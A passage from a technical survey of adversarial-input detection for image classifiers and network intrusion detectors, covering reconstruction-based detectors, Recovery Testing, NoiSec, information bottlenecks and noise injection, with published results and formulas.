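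With squared error, the ResNet-56's accuracy was between 16% and 17% for every attack and every budget tested. This does not fit the original objection very well, because if the alterations had survived reconstruction, accuracy should have been near zero and varied somewhat between attacks. More likely, the auto-encoder, which compressed 3,072 numbers into a code of 40, produced images too blurred for the ResNet-56 to recognise. The experiment therefore shows a large advantage for prediction matching when the code is narrow. It provides little evidence about wider codes, and it does not directly show how much the new objective improves detection.

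The method extends to a hidden layer. A linear layer with weights $W$ and offsets $b$ reduces the hidden-layer output $z_l$ to a few dozen numbers, and softmax turns these into something that can be compared like a prediction:

$$q(x) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W z_l(x) + b\big) .$$

Training then minimises

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x) \,\|\, p(\hat{x})\big) + \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}\big(q(x) \,\|\, q(\hat{x})\big) ,$$

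where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the hidden layer. The gain was small. On the ResNet-56, accuracy after correction rose from 80.5% to 81.5% for Carlini-Wagner and from 81.6% to 83.6% for SLIDE. These are the figures for the deepest of four layers tried, and the earliest gave almost nothing for Carlini-Wagner. The objective may itself be part of the reason. Training adjusts $W$ along with the auto-encoder, and if $W$ shrinks to zero, $q$ is the same for every input and the added term vanishes whatever the auto-encoder does.

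Vacanti and Van Looveren also sharpened the CIFAR-10 predictions during training by raising each probability to a power and rescaling. Squaring, for example, turns (0.6, 0.4) into (0.69, 0.31). They did this because the predictions were often uncertain, which made the boundaries between classes harder to learn. MagNet had softened predictions instead. Against the Carlini-Wagner and SLIDE attacks, sharpening raised accuracy after correction by about one percentage point.

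Matching predictions also changes how the detector scores damaged images. Yamaç and colleagues found that a squared-error auto-encoder rated blurred photographs as less anomalous than sharp ones. When Vacanti and Van Looveren scored CIFAR-10 images damaged by noise, blur and changes in brightness, the images that the model misclassified because of the damage scored roughly three to six times as high, on average, as those whose prediction did not change. An operator may well want a warning about such images, but in a test of adversarial detection they count as false positives.

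The two researchers worked at the software company Seldon, which maintains an open-source version of the method. Squared error is still available in that version as an extra training term, but its default weight is zero, according to Seldon's guide, *Adversarial Auto-Encoder*. The guide suggests treating only about 95% of the training images as normal when setting the threshold, even if nobody has attacked them. The target model misclassifies some training images, and these get high scores when the reconstruction restores the correct class.

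### Rebuilding earlier layers from the last one

Recovery Testing, the method of Yun and colleagues, does without a separate encoder. The target model already condenses its input on the way to the last hidden layer, so that layer's output $z_L$ can serve as the code. For each earlier layer $k$ from a chosen starting point onwards, a small network $R_k$ learns from benign data to rebuild $z_k$ from $z_L$. The error at that layer is

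$$e_k(x) = \| z_k - R_k(z_L) \|^2 .$$

$R_k$ has learned how the earlier and later layers relate for benign inputs. The error rises if an attack changes one of them out of proportion to the other. Suppose that the distance between $z_k$ and its rebuilt version is at most 1 for benign inputs. If an attack moves $z_k$ by 5 and the rebuilt version by 2, the distance between them is at least 5 − 2 − 1 = 2. Yun and colleagues prove this case. The same reasoning covers the reverse, in which $z_k$ hardly moves but the rebuilt version does, because $z_L$ has moved into the region of the wrong class. The error does not rise if an attack moves $z_k$ and its rebuilt version together.

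The score combines the errors from all $m$ rebuilt layers:

$$\mathrm{RT}(x) = \Big( \log m - H\big(\sigma(e)\big) \Big) \cdot \log\Big( \frac{1}{m} \sum_k e_k \Big) .$$

Here the softmax function $\sigma$ turns the errors into shares $s_k$. $H$ is the entropy of those shares, $-\sum_k s_k \log s_k$. It reaches its maximum, $\log m$, when all the errors are equal. The left-hand factor is therefore zero for equal errors and approaches $\log m$ when one layer dominates. The right-hand factor measures how large the errors are on average. With four layers:

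| Errors at the four layers | Mean error | Concentration (left factor) | Log of mean (right factor) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, 2.2, 1.9, 2.1 | 2.05 | 0.006 | 0.72 | 0.004 |
| 2.0, 2.2, 5.9, 2.1 | 3.05 | 1.08 | 1.12 | 1.21 |
| 3.0, 3.2, 2.9, 3.1 | 3.05 | 0.006 | 1.12 | 0.007 |

The top row shows a plausible benign input, and the other two rows each add the same total error to it. The score rises about 270-fold when the extra error falls on one layer, but hardly changes when the error is spread evenly.

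When the mean error is below 1, its logarithm is negative, so the formula gives a lower score when the error is concentrated. For example, errors of 0.1, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.1 give about −0.06, while four equal errors of 0.25 give zero. Yun and colleagues' final detector partly compensates for this by also treating unusually low scores as suspicious.

In practice the concentration factor matters much less than the example suggests. Yun and colleagues removed each factor separately and measured the average AUROC over five attacks on CIFAR-10. Removing the concentration factor lowered it from 96.4% to 95.4%, while removing the mean error lowered it to 86.4%. Most of the detector's performance on CIFAR-10 comes from the amount of error, as in the layer-wise auto-encoders of 2020.

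### The "few large shifts" assumption

The reason for measuring concentration at all is a hypothesis that Yun and colleagues call A Few Large Shifts. Let $x'$ be a changed version of a clean input $x$, and let $D_k$ be the number of values in layer $k$. The change at that layer, and its growth over the next step, are

$$d_k = \frac{\| z_k(x') - z_k(x) \|^2}{D_k}, \qquad g_k = \frac{d_{k+1}}{d_k} ,$$

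with a small constant added to the denominator of $g_k$ to avoid division by zero. The hypothesis has two parts. An attack makes the change grow beyond its benign scale in at least one step, and a small number of steps account for most of the total growth. The benign scale for each step is the mean growth under random crops, flips and noise, plus three standard deviations. This is the bound that 87.51% of attacked inputs and 3.57% of harmlessly changed ones exceeded on average. The rate for attacks varied, and for one attack on a VGG-11 network trained on CIFAR-100 it was 58%.

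Crops and flips are easier to tell apart from attacks. They change many pixels a great deal, so $d_0$ is large from the start and has less room to grow, whereas an attack starts from a tiny $d_0$. Random noise is the fairer control. In a related test by Yun and colleagues, a score combining the largest growth with a measure of the output's instability detected 88% of attacks when all three harmless changes set the benign scale and 80% when noise alone did. Much of the difference between attacks and harmless changes therefore remains under the stricter comparison.

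The location of the largest jump is harder to reconcile with Recovery Testing. On all four CIFAR-10 models in this analysis, the largest jump came most often between the last hidden layer and the logits. Recovery Testing does not cover that step because it rebuilds only layers before $z_L$. On CIFAR-100, the largest jump usually came between the last two blocks. On ImageNet, it came there for the ResNets but at the first step for the VGG networks. The hypothesis describes attacks on these models fairly well, but it doesn't fully explain why Recovery Testing works.

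*Universal and Efficient Detection of Adversarial Data* (Mumcu and Yilmaz, 2025) describes a different detector based on a similar observation, that attacks affect a network's layers unevenly. Mumcu and Yilmaz apply it to video and audio as well as images.

### Testing the logits, and the results

To cover the final step, Yun and colleagues added Logit-layer Testing, which checks whether the prediction is unstable. It applies up to six learned transformations to the input. Each starts out leaving the image unchanged, and training on benign data adjusts it until it disturbs the hidden layers as much as possible while leaving the prediction alone. For transformation $g$, let $\Delta z_g$ be the resulting change in the hidden layers. Let $\Delta p_g$ be the squared distance between the new class probabilities and a prediction that gives the original class 100%. Leaving out small constants, the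 score is

$$\mathrm{LT}(x) = \frac{1}{G} \sum_{g=1}^{G} \Big[ \log\big( H(p(x))\, \Delta p_g \big) - \log \Delta z_g \Big] .$$

If the classifier still gives the transformed image a 99% probability of belonging to the original class, $\Delta p_g$ is at most 0.0002. If the predicted class changes, it is at least 0.5. The entropy $H(p(x))$ measures how uncertain the original prediction was. Removing it from the score lowered the AUROC for PGD on CIFAR-10 from 98.6% to 59.4%. The number of transformations made little difference, and one did about as well as four.

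The combined detector ranks each of its two scores among benign scores, then converts the rank to the matching value on a standard bell curve. A median score becomes 0, and one that exceeds 97.5% of benign scores becomes 1.96. The detector squares both values and adds them, so a very high or very low value of either score can raise an alarm.

The AUROC figures below, in per cent, are for a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10 and a DenseNet-121 on ImageNet. The last column is for BEYOND, a competing 2024 detector that compares an input with altered copies of itself inside a large, separately trained network.

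| Dataset and attack | Recovery Testing | Logit-layer Testing | BEYOND |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, FGSM | 99.93 | 97.50 | 98.89 |
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 96.89 | 98.61 | 99.28 |
| CIFAR-10, Carlini-Wagner | 99.99 | 97.08 | 99.20 |
| CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | 99.99 | 99.60 | 99.16 |
| CIFAR-10, Square Attack | 85.38 | 97.47 | 99.27 |
| ImageNet, FGSM | 94.31 | 96.18 | 97.59 |
| ImageNet, PGD | 99.99 | 97.89 | 96.26 |
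| ImageNet, Carlini-Wagner | 92.18 | 94.06 | 95.46 |

Recovery Testing was weakest against Square Attack, which needs no gradients and instead tries random square patches, here up to 5,000 times per image. The size of the recovery networks is part of the reason. In a separate test, cutting them from five layers to two raised the AUROC for Square Attack by 11 points and lowered it for PGD by 2 points. A defender who tunes the networks only on gradient-based attacks may therefore choose a version that does badly against Square Attack.

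Combining the two scores usually helps. The combined detector scored 96.0% on Square Attack, far better than Recovery Testing but below Logit-layer Testing alone. On ImageNet it scored 97.6% for FGSM, better than either part. For Carlini-Wagner it scored 91.2%, worse than both. The main reason to combine them is that one part can detect attacks the other misses. Of the Carlini-Wagner and AutoAttack inputs in the growth analysis, about a tenth exceeded the benign bound for Logit-layer Testing without exceeding the growth bound at any step of the network. On ImageNet the share was between a fifth and three tenths, depending on the model.

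The method also works, though less well, on a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. The combined detector scored 95% for FGSM and 91% for PGD on CIFAR-10, and 88% and 85% on CIFAR-100. BEYOND is competitive on accuracy, but it added about 12 times the parameters of the ResNet-110, while Yun and colleagues' detector added 1.5 times. All the figures assume a zero-knowledge attacker, and detection is much weaker against one who targets the detector.

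### Feeding the residual back into the target model

The residual is what remains after subtracting the reconstruction from the input. The squared error reduces it to a single number, which discards its pattern. In *Let the Noise Speak*, Shahriar, Wang and colleagues (2024) propose NoiSec, a detector that examines this pattern.

They also object to detectors that depend on a changed prediction. Many attacks fail, for example because the attacker computed them on a substitute model, but an operator would still like to know that someone is trying. A detector that compares predictions before and after reconstruction will usually miss these failed attacks.

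NoiSec rebuilds the input with an auto-encoder trained to remove random noise from benign images, and takes the difference between the input and its reconstruction as the residual. It then feeds the residual to the target model as if it were an image and records the output of the last hidden layer, which has 256 values in the CIFAR-10 version. An anomaly detector fitted to the same layer's outputs for benign residuals scores this output. The version that worked best models the benign outputs as a mixture of ten Gaussians.

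The attacker designed the alteration to affect the target model's features, so it should activate some of them strongly even without the photograph. Random noise of the same size should produce only weak, scattered activity.

The CIFAR-10 experiment directly tested this idea. For every attacked image, Shahriar and colleagues made a benign counterpart by scrambling the alteration and adding it to the same original, so both images had the same amount of noise, arranged differently. A detector based on the size of the error cannot succeed here, and MagNet's sum of absolute errors scored between 46% and 50%.

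NoiSec's AUROC was at least 99.9% for FGSM, BIM, PGD and a universal perturbation, a single pattern that fools the model on many images. It was 97% for Carlini-Wagner and 95% for JSMA, an attack that changes only some of the pixels. At a 1% false positive rate, NoiSec caught 97% of the FGSM inputs but 59% of the Carlini-Wagner ones. These rates are rough, since there were 250 benign images per attack and 1% of that is two or three images.

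NoiSec can also detect attacks that fail to fool the classifier. Shahriar and colleagues computed attacks on a ResNet-18 and applied them to a ResNet-34. FGSM, BIM and PGD lowered the ResNet-34's accuracy only from 83% to between 81% and 82%. NoiSec still scored at least 98% on all three, while MagNet's comparison of predictions scored 51%. NoiSec did less well on transferred Carlini-Wagner inputs, detecting only 13% of them at a 1% false positive rate. A later version of the study covers six datasets, including traffic signs, medical images and audio, and reports an average AUROC of 93% for attacks computed on the target model and 88% for transferred or query-based ones.

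NoiSec needs to know in advance what benign noise looks like. In *Noise, Why Can't You Bend?* (2026), Shahriar, Wang and colleagues acknowledged that NoiSec relies on strong assumptions about this noise, for instance that it is Gaussian, and that these assumptions can fail in changing conditions. Their example is WiFi sensing, which infers people's movements from disturbances in a wireless signal.

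For each input, the NoiFi detector extracts the residual, scrambles it several times, and measures how far the target model's features move. Scrambling destroys the arrangement that made an adversarial alteration effective, so the features move a long way, whereas scrambled benign noise is still benign noise and the features move little. NoiFi's AUROC on WiFi data was between 93% and 100%.

### Locating the residual in network traffic

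Some attacks target the auto-encoder itself. Many network intrusion detectors train an auto-encoder on normal traffic and raise an alarm when the reconstruction error is high. An attacker who can lower the error gets malicious traffic through, so the total error is no longer a reliable sign. In *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Bunzel and Siwakoti (2026) instead measure where the error is concentrated.

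The PANDA attack encodes each network packet as a row of 235 bits and stacks 235 packets into a square image. The first 32 columns hold the time since the previous packet, and the rest hold addresses, port numbers and packet length. PANDA applies FGSM to the timing columns only, because changing the addresses or ports could break the underlying attack.

The detector adds up the absolute error in each column $j$ to get $e_j$ and computes the share that falls in the timing columns:

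$$S = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{32} e_j}{\sum_{j=1}^{235} e_j} .$$

If the error were spread evenly, $S$ would be 32/235, or about 0.14. Bunzel and Siwakoti flag a window of 235 packets when $S$ is 0.16 or more. For internet-connected cameras, the average $S$ was 0.04 for unaltered traffic and 0.32 for altered traffic. For ARP spoofing, in which an attacker impersonates another device on the local network, the averages were much closer, at 0.12 and 0.19.

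On 78,116 windows, half of them altered, the detector raised 2 false alarms and missed 111 attacks, a detection rate of 99.7%. It did far worse on one device, a smart light bulb, where it caught only 28% of altered port scans and 24% of altered service probes. Since the detector missed only 111 attacks across all devices, the bulb can have contributed at most about 150 of the 39,058 altered windows, too few to lower the overall rate much.

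The test was also easier than it looks. The image consists of zeros and ones and the perturbation budget was 0.5, so FGSM either leaves a bit unchanged or sets it to one half. Real packets never contain that value, and an auto-encoder trained on real bits is likely to reconstruct it badly, which adds error in exactly the columns the detector monitors. When Bunzel and Siwakoti saved the altered traffic as real packets and read it back, rounding removed most of the effect, and the intrusion detector's error returned to nearly its original level.

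They built another detector for the saved traffic, a small auto-encoder that takes only the timing bits as input. It caught 98.6% of 1,342 altered windows and raised one false alarm on the same number of unaltered windows, although most of those alterations would no longer have evaded the intrusion detector. Both methods use timing because PANDA is known to change it. An attacker who altered other fields, or who knew about the detectors, might evade them.

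## Bottleneck layers

In this literature, "bottleneck" can mean the short code in the middle of an auto-encoder, a block of three convolutions used in ResNet image classifiers, or a training penalty that limits how much information a layer passes on. The short code and the penalty deliberately discard information, and a detector can score either what they discard or how unusual the remainder is. Designers adopted the convolution block to save computation, so its value to a detector is less obvious.

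### A narrow code

Suppose a hidden layer produces 512 numbers, like the last hidden layer of SFAD's CIFAR-10 classifier, and a linear auto-encoder compresses them into 32. After training, the auto-encoder keeps the 32 perpendicular directions along which benign outputs vary most, and drops the other 480. If an attack changes the hidden-layer output by $v$ in a random direction, each of the 512 directions receives the same share of the squared length on average, so

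$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\| v_{\text{kept}} \|^2}{\| v \|^2} = \frac{32}{512} = 6.25\% .$$

If a bottleneck layer passes 6.25% of a change to the input, the other 93.75% stays in the residual and raises the reconstruction error. A change that lies entirely along the directions the bottleneck keeps passes through in full and adds nothing to the error. Real attacks probably fall between these two cases, because they push the classifier's output towards another class, and the auto-encoder has learned to keep differences between classes.

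Widening the code lets more of a random change through. Narrowing it too far causes a different problem, because the code can no longer hold all the ways in which benign outputs vary, and whatever it drops also counts as error. As an illustration, suppose benign outputs vary along 64 of the 512 directions, following a bell curve with variance 1 in each, and an attack adds a random change of squared length 10:

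| Code size | Average error, benign | Average error, attacked |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 48 | 57.7 |
| 32 | 32 | 41.4 |
| 64 | 0 | 8.8 |
| 256 | 0 | 5 |
| 512 | 0 | 0 |

With a code of size 32, the benign errors have a standard deviation of 8, so the extra 9.4 for adversarial inputs is easy to miss and the AUROC is only about 80%. Codes of size 64 and 256 both separate the two groups perfectly in this idealised case. But real benign outputs have some scatter in every direction, so the smaller margin at 256 would start to cause detection errors.

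Lamb, Binas and colleagues (2018), in *Fortified Networks*, varied the size of the auto-encoder in practice. Their method is mainly a defence. It inserts auto-encoders between the layers of a classifier and passes the reconstruction on to the next layer in place of the original output $h_k$:

$$\hat{h}_k = D_k\big(E_k(h_k + n_k)\big) ,$$

where $n_k$ is Gaussian noise. The classifier and auto-encoders train together on benign and adversarial inputs, and in both cases the auto-encoder has to rebuild the clean hidden-layer output. Lamb and colleagues propose the reconstruction error as a warning signal that comes with the defence.

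For networks that classify handwritten digits, one group of researchers divided an auto-encoder's total reconstruction error on adversarial inputs by its total on clean ones. As they reduced the auto-encoder's capacity, this ratio stayed roughly constant when it reconstructed a hidden layer, but fell rapidly towards zero when it reconstructed the image itself. They concluded that adversarial inputs are much easier to detect in the hidden layers.

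The hidden-layer result makes sense if benign hidden-layer outputs vary along only a few directions, because even a small code can then hold most of the variation. The image result is harder to explain. A code that is too small should leave a large error on both clean and adversarial images, which pushes the ratio towards 1. Lost capacity alone doesn't explain a ratio below 1, which means that the adversarial images had the smaller error. A ratio of totals is also a poor measure of how much the two groups' errors overlap, which determines the detection rate.

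Classification accuracy shows the same pattern, though less strongly. Under FGSM on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 81.8% with the auto-encoder in the hidden layers, 79.8% with it on the input, and 79.3% with adversarial training alone. Lamb and colleagues acknowledge that the defence had only been shown to work together with adversarial training.

They also cite a theoretical result that explains one of the blind spots of reconstruction error. For an ideal auto-encoder $r$ trained to remove Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$ from data with density $p$,

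$$\frac{r(x) - x}{\sigma^2} \to \nabla \log p(x) \quad \text{as } \sigma \to 0 .$$

The error is therefore zero wherever the density is flat. This includes the peaks, where benign data are most common, and the lowest point of a valley between two peaks. Changing the size of the code doesn't remove this problem.

### The 1×1, 3×3, 1×1 block

A convolutional layer produces a stack of feature maps, called channels, so each position in the image has one number per channel. A 1×1 convolution replaces the numbers at each position with weighted sums of those numbers. A 3×3 convolution also includes the numbers at the eight neighbouring positions in each sum, so it needs nine times as many multiplications for the same number of channels.

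*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) uses bottleneck blocks to limit training time. In the early blocks of its 50-layer ResNet, a 1×1 convolution reduces 256 channels to 64, a 3×3 convolution works on those 64, and another 1×1 convolution restores the 256. Each such block has about 70,000 weights, whereas two 3×3 convolutions on all 256 channels would have 1.18 million. The paper reports that networks without bottlenecks also gained accuracy as they got deeper.

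In a ResNet, a shortcut adds the bottleneck block's input to its output. A full-width copy of the input therefore bypasses the narrow part, so the block does not limit what reaches the next layer.

SFAD uses the block for another purpose. It attaches a small classifier to each of the target model's last three layers, and the block is part of that classifier. Aldahdooh and colleagues justify this with two papers by Linfeng Zhang and colleagues, *SCAN* (2019) and *Be Your Own Teacher* (2019), which found bottleneck layers useful in shallow classifiers. Those papers divide a network into sections and attach a bottleneck layer and a classifier after each one. For section $i$ of $C$, the training loss is

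$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}(q^i, y) + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(q^i, q^C) + \lambda \| F_i - F_C \|^2 .$$

The cross-entropy term CE rewards predicting the correct class $y$, the KL term rewards agreement with the deepest classifier's prediction $q^C$, and the last term brings the section's features $F_i$ closer to the deepest features $F_C$.

*Be Your Own Teacher* gives two reasons for the bottleneck layer. It reduces interference between classifiers that are training the same network, and it provides features that the last loss term can match to the deepest ones. Neither reason applies well to SFAD, whose classifiers take their input from the layers of an already trained network and have no such loss term. The methods in both papers were also designed for accuracy on ordinary images, so the papers offer no direct evidence about attacks.

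The block could still help simply by recombining the channels with different weights. The features in a hidden layer suit the target model's remaining layers, and an attacker computes the alteration to exploit those layers, so a classifier that weights the channels differently may respond differently to it. This is consistent with Aldahdooh and colleagues' view that a detector that uses raw outputs is too similar to the target model, but any extra trained layers might have the same effect.

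SFAD's version also differs from the original because its three convolutions narrow from 1,024 to 512 to 256 channels and never widen again. The 3×3 convolution alone has 4.7 million weights, so the block keeps little of the original's efficiency. In SFAD's own tests, however, removing the block sharply reduced detection of PGD attacks on CIFAR-10.

### The variational information bottleneck

The number of units is a crude limit on information, because a single number with enough decimal places can encode a great deal. The information bottleneck, which Naftali Tishby and colleagues proposed in 1999, limits the information itself. Let $X$ be the input, $Y$ its class and $Z$ the code. The mutual information $I(Z;Y)$ measures how much knowing the code reduces uncertainty about the class. The goal is to maximise

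$$I(Z;Y) - \beta\, I(Z;X) ,$$

so the code should be informative about the class but otherwise contain as little as possible about the input. A larger $\beta$ means stronger compression.

Neither quantity can be computed exactly for a typical neural network. Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, replaced them with bounds that can. Their encoder maps each input to a Gaussian distribution $p(z|x)$, with a mean and a spread that the network computes, and draws the code from it at random. A classifier $q(y|z)$ stands in for the true probability of each class given the code. A fixed reference distribution $r(z)$, here a Gaussian centred on zero, stands in for the overall distribution of codes. A Kullback-Leibler divergence is never negative, so using $q$ can only lower the estimate of $I(Z;Y)$, and using $r$ can only raise the estimate of $I(Z;X)$:

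$$I(Z;Y) \ge \mathbb{E}\big[\log q(y|z)\big] + H(Y), \qquad I(Z;X) \le \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(z|x)\,\|\,r(z)\big)\big] .$$

The entropy of the classes, $H(Y)$, does not depend on the network. Training therefore minimises, for each example,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log q(y|z)\big] + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p(z|x)\,\|\,r(z)\big) .$$

The left-hand term is the ordinary classification loss. The divergence on the right is called the rate. For a code of one number with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, it equals

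$$\tfrac12\big(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma^2\big) .$$

If $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = 1$, the rate is zero because the code is pure noise and contains no information about the input. The rate rises to 2.3 when $\mu = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, and to 14.3 when $\mu = 5$ and $\sigma = 0.1$. The penalty therefore keeps the codes of benign inputs centred near zero and as noisy as accurate classification allows.

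The code can be compressed heavily with little loss of accuracy. Alemi and colleagues applied the method to the last hidden layer of a large ImageNet classifier, which produces 1,536 numbers per image. A code containing about 45 bits of information gave 80.1% accuracy, close to the original network's 80.4%. Without the penalty, the code contained over 10,000 bits and accuracy was 78.9%. On handwritten digits, however, errors rose steeply once the code held less than $\log_2 10$, or 3.3 bits, the minimum needed to distinguish ten equally common classes.

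### The rate as a detection score

The rate is computed separately for each input, so it can serve as a detection score without further training. It resembles the latent norm in Wójcik and colleagues' layer-wise detector, except that their code has to reconstruct the hidden-layer output and the code here only has to predict the class.

*Uncertainty in the Variational Information Bottleneck* (Alemi, Fischer and Dillon, 2018) tested the rate on a network trained to classify small pictures of clothing. The rate distinguished handwritten digits from clothing with an AUROC of 93%. The entropy of the class probabilities reached 83% in the same network and 73% in a network without a bottleneck. For clothes turned upside down, the rate reached 90%. A much simpler method did slightly better on these, at 92%: dividing the logits of the network without a bottleneck by 100 before computing the entropy.

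Entropy and rate also measure different things. An item halfway between two kinds of clothing can have high entropy and a low rate, because it is ambiguous but looks normal. A handbag with an unusually long handle had a high rate, although the network confidently classified it as a handbag. A high rate with low entropy is the useful combination for detecting adversarial inputs, which often produce confident predictions.

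Fischer (2020), in *The Conditional Entropy Bottleneck*, included adversarial inputs. His variant, CEB, penalises $I(X;Z|Y)$, the information about the input that remains in the code once the class is known. The ideal is what Fischer calls the minimum necessary information, where the code contains exactly what is needed to predict the class and nothing else. The AUROC figures on the clothing pictures were, in per cent:

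| Inputs to detect | Entropy, no bottleneck | Rate, weak compression | Rate, strong compression | Rate, CEB, strong compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 93.5 | 100.0 | 57.1 | 100.0 |
| Handwritten digits | 88.4 | 100.0 | 66.7 | 94.4 |
| Upside-down clothes | 88.6 | 100.0 | 52.7 | 90.7 |
| Carlini-Wagner attack | 90.7 | 100.0 | 98.7 | 99.7 |

The two middle columns are for the standard variational bottleneck. With strong compression, this model lost some information it needed for classification, and its rate hardly distinguished upside-down clothes from normal ones. Fischer concluded that too little information in the code harms detection, while too much may not.

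This is only half of the trade-off in the linear example, where too wide a code was also harmful. Reconstruction error detects the part of an attack that the code leaves out, so a wide code hides the attack, whereas the rate can detect an attack only if it enters the code. An attack that enters the code also reaches the classifier, however, and can still fool it. The Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded against 55% of inputs with weak compression and 36% with strong compression.

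The detection results for the Carlini-Wagner attack are impressive, but the attack only tried to change the prediction. An attacker who knew that the rate was used for detection could add it to the attack's loss. The images were also simple, and the bottleneck had only four dimensions.

### How much of an attack a bottleneck stops

Early results suggested that a bottleneck could also protect the classifier itself. When Alemi and colleagues tried to make their 45-bit ImageNet model label 30 images as soccer balls, the attack succeeded on 17, whereas it always succeeded on models without a bottleneck. The 45-bit model still misclassified all 30 altered images, but the alterations had to be nearly seven times as large on average as for a comparable network without a bottleneck. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (Fischer and Alemi, 2020) reported that CEB models outperformed an adversarially trained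 one, even on the attack used in that training.

A year later, Alemi took part in a re-evaluation that overturned much of this. *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models* (Korshunova, Stutz and colleagues, 2021) found signs of gradient obfuscation, in which the model's gradients misdirect an attack even though adversarial inputs exist nearby. One sign came from FGSM with perturbations of up to half the pixel range. Perturbations that large can turn every image solid grey, so accuracy on ten classes shouldn't exceed 10%, yet the bottleneck models scored higher. Restarting PGD from more and more random points reduced accuracy on handwritten digits to zero.

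On CIFAR-10, even some networks with no defence seemed more robust than an adversarially trained one under a standard PGD test. Stronger attacks, including parts of AutoAttack, reduced the undefended networks' accuracy to zero. The accuracy of the CEB models varied widely with the random starting weights, and the best kept 15.8%. Fischer had argued against gradient obfuscation as an explanation because attacks computed on other models also failed. His network was much larger, so this was not an exact replication, but it shows that the kind of test behind the earlier claims was too weak to support them.

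Korshunova and colleagues also built a toy problem to test whether a bottleneck discards fragile features. The reliable feature ranged from −10 to 10 and always had the same sign as the label. The fragile one ranged from −1 to 1 and matched the label's sign 90% of the time. An ideal bottleneck would pass on only one bit, the sign of the reliable feature. The training objective permits this solution, but ordinary training produced a bottleneck that also used the fragile feature, and shifting that feature by 1 was enough to cause errors.

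*Adversarial Robustness of Bottleneck Injected Deep Neural Networks for Task-Oriented Communication* (Furutanpey, Frangoudis and colleagues, 2024) compares bottlenecks at two depths in systems where a small device compresses an image and sends the code to a server for classification. The shallow version replaces the network's first layers with a small variational auto-encoder, which learns to reproduce an early hidden-layer output. The deep version puts the bottleneck just before the output layer and trains it on class labels. The table gives the accuracy a ResNet-50 loses under attack, in percentage points. EAD is related to the Carlini-Wagner attack but favours changing fewer pixels.

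| Attack | CIFAR-10, no bottleneck | CIFAR-10, shallow | CIFAR-10, deep | ImageNet, no bottleneck | ImageNet, shallow | ImageNet, deep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 68.6 | 42.9 | 34.1 | 39.7 | 28.9 | 23.1 |
| EAD | 85.1 | 9.1 | 7.9 | 32.6 | 7.0 | 4.8 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 88.9 | 7.2 | 6.5 | 34.1 | 10.0 | 5.4 |
| JSMA | 85.1 | 19.6 | 16.1 | 34.5 | 10.1 | 5.5 |

These figures are approximate. The loss of 88.9 points, for instance, exceeds the study's 85% average accuracy on CIFAR-10 before any attack. Even so, both bottlenecks greatly reduced the damage from EAD, Carlini-Wagner and JSMA, and the deep one did somewhat better. FGSM remained the most damaging attack.

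Furutanpey and colleagues suggest that this is because a bottleneck filters out concentrated changes more easily than diffuse ones. FGSM changes nearly every pixel slightly, while the other attacks concentrate on fewer pixels. Gradient obfuscation is another possible explanation, since Carlini-Wagner and EAD need reliable gradients over many steps, whereas FGSM uses the gradient only once. Lamb and colleagues list a single-step attack beating an iterative one as a warning sign of gradient obfuscation. The comparison is not quite fair because the attacks had different budgets, but the study used neither random restarts nor AutoAttack, so obfuscation remains possible.

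The deep bottleneck's advantage also has two possible causes, its depth and its narrowness. For a CIFAR-10 image, it passed on about 32 bits, compared with about 580 for the shallow one, which makes it about 18 times narrower. A shallow bottleneck must stay wide to preserve any detail that later layers might use. Most hidden-layer detectors have the same constraint at their earlier layers.

The bottleneck also gave the attacker something new to target. Furutanpey and colleagues used an attack that alters an image so that an auto-encoder's output resembles a different, chosen image. They applied it to 10,000 handwritten digits with "1" as the target. The number of images classified as 1 was higher with the deep bottleneck than without it for all three networks:

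| Network | Classified as 1, no bottleneck | Classified as 1, deep bottleneck | Accuracy, no bottleneck | Accuracy, deep bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 927 | 1,802 | 61.6% | 52.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 879 | 1,126 | 76.6% | 72.7% |
| ResNet-101 | 448 | 1,641 | 33.2% | 34.7% |

About a tenth of the images are 1s, so the ResNet-50 count is close to what an unattacked model would give. The other two counts are well above it, which shows that the attack could steer the prediction through the code. Overall accuracy did not fall as consistently, and for ResNet-101 it was slightly higher with the bottleneck. The study did not run this attack on the shallow version, which is closer to the auto-encoders used in detectors because its decoder rebuilds a hidden-layer output.

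## Noise injection

The variational information bottleneck adds random noise to a code to limit how much information it can hold. Detectors use noise in two other ways. Noise added during training changes what a network learns. At test time, the detector adds a little noise to the input or the model and measures how much the prediction changes, on the theory that predictions are less stable for adversarial inputs than for benign ones.

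### What noise in training does

The effect is easiest to see in a linear model that predicts a number $y$ from an input $x$ with weights $w$. If every training input receives fresh noise $n$ with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$ in each coordinate, the average squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y - w \cdot (x+n))^2\big] = (y - w \cdot x)^2 + \sigma^2 \| w \|^2 .$$

The noise acts as a penalty on large weights, so the model learns to react less to small changes. In *Parametric Noise Injection*, He, Rakin and Fan (2019) apply this idea to deep networks. They inject Gaussian noise into either the hidden-layer outputs or the weights at each layer, and adjust the noise during training as well. They aim to make the classifier harder to fool rather than to detect adversarial inputs.

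In an auto-encoder, training noise does some of the work of a narrow code. Suppose benign data vary along some direction with variance $v$, and the auto-encoder must rebuild the clean value from a noisy one. The best linear reconstruction multiplies the noisy value by

$$\frac{v}{v + \sigma^2} .$$

With a noise variance of 0.1, the auto-encoder keeps 91% of any change along a direction in which benign data have variance 1, but only 9% along a direction in which they have variance 0.01. Almost all of an attack along the low-variance direction therefore stays in the residual, even though no layer is narrow. This helps explain how MagNet's CIFAR-10 auto-encoder could work without a small code. An attack along a high-variance direction passes through, as it does with a bottleneck.

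### The margin and the chance of a flip

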